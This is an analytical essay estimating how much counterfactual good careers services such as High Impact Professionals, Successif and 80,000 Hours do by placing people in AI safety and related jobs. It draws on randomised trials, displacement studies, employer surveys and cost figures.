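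Readers might recognise individuals in groups this small, especially someone who moved from an unusual profession into a well-known organisation. Services could avoid most of this risk by combining several rounds and reporting seniority in broad bands. Coefficient Giving could require its grantees to report the same fields, so that a service that counts placements strictly doesn't look worse than one that counts everything.

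## How much of a placement the service caused, and at what cost

If a careers service helps the bank's security engineer get a job at an AI safety organisation, how much good it did depends on whether she would have got there anyway, whom the organisation would otherwise have hired, and what she stopped doing. A reader of Probably Good's results asked how it separates the moves it caused from those that would have happened anyway, and didn't expect the problem to be fully solvable. The problem probably can't be fully solved, but writing down the calculation shows which parts of it matter most.

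### The calculation

The good that a service does for each dollar it spends is roughly

N × p × (a − w) ÷ C

- N is the number of placements.
- p is the chance that a placement would not have happened without the service.
- a is how much more the person achieves in the job than the next-best hire would have.
- w is the value of the work she left.
- C is what the service cost.

The values a and w also have to be in dollars. One way to convert them is to ask how large a donation a well-informed funder would consider equally good.

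The table is for a hypothetical service that spends $500,000 a year and places 20 people, each of whom leaves work worth $10,000. It shows the value produced per dollar for different guesses about the other two terms.

| Chance the placement would not have happened otherwise | Hire adds $20,000 over the next-best | Hire adds $100,000 | Hire adds $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.04 | $0.36 | $1.56 |
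| 30% | $0.12 | $1.08 | $4.68 |
| 60% | $0.24 | $2.16 | $9.36 |

The best case is more than 200 times as good as the worst, even though both assume the same 20 placements and the same budget, and none of the guesses is absurd. A service could make twice as many placements as another and still matter less to a donor if the other chose the right people.

The chance p doesn't show when the engineer would have moved without help. If she would have moved a year later and stays in the job for five years, the service caused about a fifth of her work there. People who expect dangerous AI soon may think the first year is worth more than the other four.

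The work she left usually matters little, because the bank will hire another engineer and the world loses only the difference between their work. But an official who leaves pandemic planning for AI policy may give up work about as valuable as her new work, so a − w could be close to zero or negative. Lost donations also count, since someone who gives away $25,000 a year from a large salary may have to stop when she takes a pay cut.

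Services can still double count a move after multiplying by p. If the engineer would have stayed at the bank without Successif's advice, and would also have stayed without a headhunter's message, each service can rightly claim full credit for her move.

### Whether people would have moved anyway

Selective services admit some people who would have changed careers anyway, and even a small share of such people greatly reduces the number of transitions the service caused. If 5% of HIP's 359 participants would have changed careers without the programme, HIP caused about 61 of the participants' 79 transitions. If 15% would have, it caused about 25.

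Comparing participants with the applicants HIP turned down would not show how many placements the programme caused, because HIP turned those applicants down partly for seeming less likely to succeed. Comparing people who finished a programme with people who dropped out is worse, because keener people are more likely to finish. Participants can say how much they think the programme helped, but they don't know what would have happened if they hadn't taken part.

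Random assignment solves this problem. If chance alone decides which applicants get help, the two groups should be alike on average in ambition and talent, so a later difference between them is evidence that the help worked.

#### The animal advocacy trials

Animal Advocacy Careers, a service for people who want to help animals, ran two such trials of altruistic career advice. One tested a call of about an hour, similar to those at 80,000 Hours. The other tested an online course of about nine weeks that ended with help in making a career plan. In each trial, the organisation offered the service to a random half of the applicants and told the other half it could not help them. It registered its plans for both studies in advance and surveyed all applicants six months after they applied.

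| | One-to-one call | Online course |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 134 | 321 |
| Offered the service | 68 | 161 |
| Took it up | 62 | 120 did at least a tenth; 42 finished |
| Staff time to set up and run | About 15 weeks | About 10 weeks |
| Clearest difference from the control group | More career-related actions | More changes to career plans |

The share of people who reported a new role that they thought could help animals was about 10 percentage points higher in the call group than in the control group. The share who had discussed their career plans in depth several times was higher by a similar amount. In the course group, the share who had made small changes to their long-term plans was about 20 percentage points higher than in the control group. Neither service seemed to change people's attitudes, such as their views on which causes matter most. The organisation compared everyone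 it had invited, not only those who took part, which was right given how few people finished the course.

These results are encouraging but weak. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the data with different methods and found effects of a similar size, none of them statistically significant. The trial of the calls was also very small. If 20% of the control group had found a new role, a trial with 67 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if calls raised that share to about 42%, which an hour-long conversation is unlikely to do.

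Missing answers are a more serious problem. More people dropped out of the survey from the control groups than from the groups offered help, and those who remained differed between the groups in ways the services could not have caused. David Reinstein, an economist who had given feedback on the study, thought this made it impossible to be confident that either service had any effect. Nobody knows why the remaining people in the control groups replied. Perhaps they did so only if they had good news, which would make the services look less effective than they were, or perhaps only if they were unusually patient.

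Animal Advocacy Careers also looked up applicants' jobs on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied, a method that doesn't rely on disappointed applicants answering a survey. It found the results promising, though it had to judge the jobs subjectively and many people would not have had time to move. Reinstein thought this was the most useful part to extend, with the jobs rated by someone who did not know which applicants had received help.

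The trials are the closest available evidence on 80,000 Hours' single calls. They are much weaker evidence about Successif, which keeps working with people until they have moved, and about mid-career people, whose moves are slower and require them to give up more. Animal Advocacy Careers came to think that people with professional expertise in hard-to-fill roles were a promising group to approach, but the trials did not test this impression, which came from its own data.

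The cost comparison probably carries over better. An extra call took about two hours of staff time, including preparation and follow-up, while an extra place on the course took almost none. The organisation guessed that calls did slightly more for each person and that the course did slightly more for the money. With its self-guided Career Impact Track, HIP is also betting that a format needing less staff time will do more for the money, even if it does less for each person.

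### Who would have got the job instead

For its 15 headhunting cases from 2025, 80,000 Hours counted only people whom the employer was not already considering and who had not applied by another route. This test is much stricter than taking credit for every hire from a list, and a hiring manager can confirm both conditions in a minute.

80,000 Hours also says the 15 roles "otherwise likely wouldn't have been filled", but the test does not establish that. An employer that had never heard of the engineer may still have had a good runner-up ready to start, and the engineer might have seen the advertisement herself a week later. The test can also be too strict. If a manager had set the engineer's application aside and took a second look only because an 80,000 Hours headhunter recommended her, the service would have caused the hire but wouldn't count it.

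The test doesn't account for displacement, in which one candidate takes a job that another would have got. How much this matters depends on what the other candidate does next. Suppose the engineer would do work worth 130 a year and the runner-up work worth 100. If the runner-up goes back to ordinary work, the field gains 30. If he instead takes a second AI safety job from somebody who would have done work worth 80, the field gains another 20, for a total of 50. If he fills a post that would have stayed empty, the field gains the full 130, assuming he does equally good work there. Taking a job from a strong competitor can therefore do a lot of good if the competitor finds other useful work in the field.

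#### How much better the best candidate is

The gap between the best candidate and the second best is the hardest term to estimate. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) models it by drawing imaginary applicants at random and comparing the top two. The result depends on how ability varies among applicants.

If ability follows a normal distribution, as height nearly does, the gap between the best candidate and the runner-up shrinks as more people apply and levels off at about 0.3 standard deviations. Losing the best candidate is then only a modest setback, because the runner-up is nearly as good. If ability follows a log-normal distribution, as income roughly does, most people are mediocre at the job and a few are far better. The gap then grows with the number of applicants, since a larger pool is more likely to include someone exceptional.

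If productivity is log-normally distributed, its logarithm follows a bell curve, so a gap of 0.3 standard deviations on that curve corresponds to a ratio between two candidates' productivity. With a standard deviation of 1, the best candidate is about 35% more productive than the next (e^0.3 ≈ 1.35). With a standard deviation of 0.4, the best candidate is about 13% more productive (e^0.12 ≈ 1.13). In 80,000 Hours' simulations with a standard deviation of 0.4, the gap stayed the same as the pool got larger.

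So a job could in principle have 670 applicants and still go to someone irreplaceable. 80,000 Hours was very unsure which distribution fits real jobs, and had seen evidence that output is normally distributed even among doctors. It also noted that people who would be terrible at a job, or who could get a more senior one, rarely apply, so real applicants may be more alike than the model assumes. When an employer hires many people at once, the gap between the last person hired and the next candidate nearly disappears. In the log-normal model, the gap between the tenth and eleventh candidates is only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second.

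Employers also misjudge candidates. When 80,000 Hours added these errors to the model, the differences shrank, because the candidate who looks best sometimes just had a good day. An employer that reran its hiring round with different work-test questions might well choose someone else. This weakens the claim by High Impact Professionals' director that the top candidate for a senior job is often much stronger than the next. She may be right about the candidates but overestimate how reliably employers identify the strongest one.

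#### What employers say a hire is worth

In 2024 Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at a meeting of leaders from organisations that build and support the EA movement. It asked how much money would make up for hiring their second choice instead of their first in a typical hiring round, and how much would make up for leaving the job empty. It also asked how much the whole community would need to receive to make up for a person of the same potential not joining it.

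| Average answer | Junior hire | Senior hire |
|---|---|---|
| First choice instead of second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Job filled instead of left empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| A similar person joins the community | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

A service that places a senior person could use any of the three figures, and the largest is 16 times the smallest. The right kind of figure is $455,278 if the employer had a runner-up and $1.45 million if the post would have stayed empty. 80,000 Hours' test doesn't establish which would have happened, a difference of about $1 million per senior hire based on these answers. The community figure covers a lifetime of work by somebody who would otherwise never have joined, so it would be a poor choice for a 50-year-old who had already decided to work on AI risk before contacting anyone.

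None of the figures is very reliable. Answers to each question typically spanned two to three orders of magnitude, so a few very high ones raise the averages. Respondents had half an hour for the whole survey, and some found the questions too difficult. They knew how their first choices had turned out but had only interviewed their second choices. Few of them were likely to be hiring for roles such as security at an AI company. The ratio may be more useful than the amounts. For both junior and senior jobs, the gap in value between the first and second choices was a little under a third of the value of filling the post at all.

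### Experiments that measured displacement

Most trials of help for job-seekers compare people who got help with people who did not. If the first group took jobs from the second, the harm to the second group makes the help look more effective than it was. Earlier experiments on job counselling tended to find that it worked, but few could rule out this effect.

*Do labor market policies have displacement effects?* (Crepon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment designed to test whether helping some job-seekers reduces other people's chances of finding work. It studied a French programme in which private agencies gave intensive help to young people who had at least two years of higher education and had been out of work for six months or more. The government paid the agencies partly by results. The researchers randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible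 job-seekers to be offered help (none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all), then randomly chose the individuals. This let them compare people who were not offered help with similar people in places where nobody was.

J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials of social programmes, reports that after eight months, job-seekers offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a lasting job than others in the same area. But those who weren't offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have one than job-seekers in areas without the programme. The programme therefore raised the chance of a lasting job for those offered help by only about 0.4 points. After twelve months, even the difference within areas had disappeared.

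Crepon and colleagues found that displacement was worst in weak labour markets and where job-seekers competed mainly with other educated workers. The AI safety job market looks similar, because nearly everyone who applies has a degree and many applicants compete for few advertised posts.

However, the French programme was meant to get more people into work, so a job that went to one graduate instead of another did not count as a gain. An AI safety organisation gains from hiring a better head of security, even if the runner-up loses as much in salary as the winner gains. Employers in the field also say that they sometimes leave senior posts empty when no candidate is good enough, and a service that fills one of those posts displaces nobody. The French result therefore matters much more for a service that helps ordinary candidates prepare for popular research jobs than for one that finds chief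 operating officers.

Displacement was smaller in an experiment in Côte d'Ivoire, where Crepon and Premand studied subsidised apprenticeships. They randomised both which of the positions opened by firms the programme would fill and which of the interested young people would get one. They used the lottery among young people to estimate the share of apprentices who would have found an apprenticeship anyway (0.26), and the lottery among positions to estimate how often firms took a subsidised apprentice in place of another (0.23). Each subsidised apprentice therefore added roughly three-quarters of a new position.

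That number should not be applied to careers advice, because advice, unlike a subsidy, does not make it cheaper for a firm to take on one more person. It may be a better guide to programmes that pay people while they try out AI safety work, such as the Generator Residency, though apprentices in Abidjan differ from programme managers in Berkeley in most other ways. The two lotteries are more useful to the careers services than the result, because a headhunter also chooses among both vacancies and candidates.

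### What HIP's multiplier means

High Impact Professionals estimated that it produced $2.5 million in counterfactual impact in 2025, or 16.2 times what it spent, which implies spending of about $154,000. That is believable for an organisation with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff, since it comes to about $96,000 per full-time position, including all other expenses.

The $2.5 million covers about 70 new giving pledges as well as more than 50 career changes, and HIP's summary does not give separate figures for the two. If the pledges were worth nothing, the career changes would be worth at most $50,000 each on average. But HIP expects the pledges made through its Pledge Club to move more money than its annual running costs, so they account for at least $154,000 of the total, which lowers the limit to about $47,000 per career change. If the pledges make up half of the total, the limit is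 $25,000.

The year before, High Impact Professionals (HIP) had estimated more than $1.8 million from 36 career changes and 26 pledges, which is also about $50,000 per career change if one ignores the pledges. The number of pledges per career change nearly doubled in 2025, which should have raised the total per career change. It didn't, which suggests that HIP now gives a lower value to a career change, a pledge or both. HIP did switch to updated assumptions about pledges from Giving What We Can, which may explain this.

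HIP's estimate of $50,000 is modest compared with the figures in the survey of EA leaders. If a typical participant is worth $455,278 more than the runner-up, the survey's average for a senior hire, HIP would need to have caused only one in nine of its career changes to justify the full amount. If the difference is $88,737, the average for a junior hire, HIP would need to have caused more than half. HIP's participants are experienced, but some start again in fairly junior jobs.

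HIP's multiplier looks better than the 7× that Giving What We Can reports for the same year ($16 million of value at a cost of $2.3 million), but the two measure different things. Giving What We Can counts money it expects to reach effective charities, while much of HIP's total is probably work that somebody had to put a price on. HIP's two sources of value can also conflict. A participant who pledges 10% of her salary and then takes a job at half the pay will give half as much.

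HIP's $154,000 cost figure leaves out unpaid time. The roughly 216 people who took part in 2025 each spent about 24 hours on the programme, or about 5,200 hours in total, worth about $260,000 at $50 an hour. Including that time would bring the multiplier down to about 6, and adding the volunteer facilitators' hours would lower it slightly further. A donor can reasonably ignore the participants' hours, because they chose to spend them on their own careers, but someone assessing whether the programme is a good use of everyone's time should count them.

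A past multiplier is also weak evidence of what the next dollar will do. High Impact Professionals (HIP) has five staff and plans to have about 14 within two years. At $96,000 each, 14 people would cost about $1.35 million a year, and keeping the multiplier at 16.2 would require almost $22 million of impact a year. At $50,000 per career change, that is around 440 career changes a year. HIP hopes to support "hundreds", which is at least consistent with that number, but it would have to find several times as many participants without accepting people who gain less from the programme.

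### What the other services cost

Open Philanthropy's advising grants to Successif total $1,927,570, of which $778,570 came before the two-year grant of 2024. A further $227,000 in June 2025 paid for RAISEimpact, which Good Ventures' *Successif — AI Safety Management Consulting* (2025) describes as consulting for the leaders of AI safety organisations on management and culture. That project may help employers look after the people they hire, but it does not provide career advice.

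One could estimate Successif's cost per person by dividing the advising grants by the roughly 200 people it had advised by July 2025, but the result depends heavily on one's assumptions.

| Assumption | Money | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successif had spent all of the advising grants | $1,927,570 | 200 | $9,600 |
| It had spent half of the 2024 grant | $1,353,070 | 200 | $6,800 |
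| The same, and the first 102 advisees are not among the 200 | $1,353,070 | 302 | $4,500 |

Even these figures treat advising as Successif's only work. Its workshops, research and training also cost money, so the true cost of advising is lower. But Successif was also asking other donors for money in 2023, which would make the cost higher. Anything from $3,000 to $10,000 per person seems possible.

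If a fifth of advisees moved into AI risk work, at a cost of $6,800 per advisee, each move would cost $34,000. If Successif caused 30% of those moves, each move it caused would cost about $113,000. The fifth and the 30% are both guesses. On the survey's figures, $113,000 could still be excellent value for a senior hire, but poor value for a junior one.

The total budget of 80,000 Hours is even less useful for estimating the cost of advising, because it also pays for a podcast, videos and a website. 80,000 Hours spent about $10.4 million in 2024, including about $3 million on marketing. The rest comes to roughly $200,000 per full-time worker, or $110 an hour. At that rate, a call that takes three to six hours of an adviser's time costs $330 to $670.

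Headhunting looks cheap by the same method. At five hours each, the 491 searches up to mid-2025 would have cost about $270,000 in staff time, or $11,000 for each of the 24 known placements. Staff time actually cost less because many of the searches were automated, though building the database and software cost extra. With costs this low, whether headhunting is worthwhile depends almost entirely on how many of the 24 posts would otherwise have gone to someone nearly as good.

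### A trial the services could run

HIP could run a randomised trial of its group programme by accepting its strongest applicants as usual, rejecting those it is confident it can't help, and drawing lots among the rest. It already has to refuse some of this middle group, and a lottery is no less fair than a reviewer's decision on a close case.

If 10% of these people would change careers within a year without the programme and 20% would with it, HIP would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Its most recent rounds had about 105 participants each, so the trial would take at least two rounds, and more if lottery winners filled only some of the places. If the programme raised the rate only from 15% to 20%, the trial would need about 900 people in each group, too many for HIP at its present size.

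The effect is even harder to detect if only moves into AI risk work count. If the programme doubled the share of people who made such a move from 2.5% to 5%, detecting that would also take about 900 people in each group. HIP could pool its results with Successif's, or 80,000 Hours could run the trial. For two years, 80,000 Hours could offer 450 of its roughly 1,400 annual calls by lottery to borderline applicants. Applicants who lost the lottery could still use its AI advisor, so the trial would show how much a human adviser adds to the AI one.

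A waiting list would feel kinder than a refusal, but people would have to wait at least a year for the comparison to mean much, because HIP's participants often take many months to change jobs. Some would put off their job search until their turn came, which would make the programme look better than it is. A refusal might have the same effect by discouraging people. HIP could limit this by telling everyone who loses the lottery that chance decided it, and by sending them the free workbook.

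The outcome should be each person's job after 12 and 24 months, taken from public profiles and rated by someone who does not know who was in the programme. HIP could pay people without a profile to answer a short survey, and should offer both groups the same amount, because uneven response rates between groups badly weakened the animal advocacy trials.

None of this would measure displacement, but a headhunter could estimate it from the employer's side. 80,000 Hours receives more requests for searches than it can handle. Among requests it considers equally important, it could choose randomly which to serve, then check six months later whether each job was filled and how satisfied the manager was. If employers fill 80% of such jobs on their own and 90% with a search, about 200 served and 200 unserved requests would be enough to detect the difference. 80,000 Hours carried out 187 searches in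 the second quarter of 2026, so collecting that many requests might take half a year.

In the meantime, services could take the much cheaper step of asking employers, whenever they learn of a placement, whom the employer would otherwise have hired and how much worse that person would have been. Employers have also nominated more than 200 runners-up to HIP's directory, and HIP could find out in a couple of days where those people were working a year later. If most had found other jobs in the field, displacement would be a much smaller worry than it was in France.
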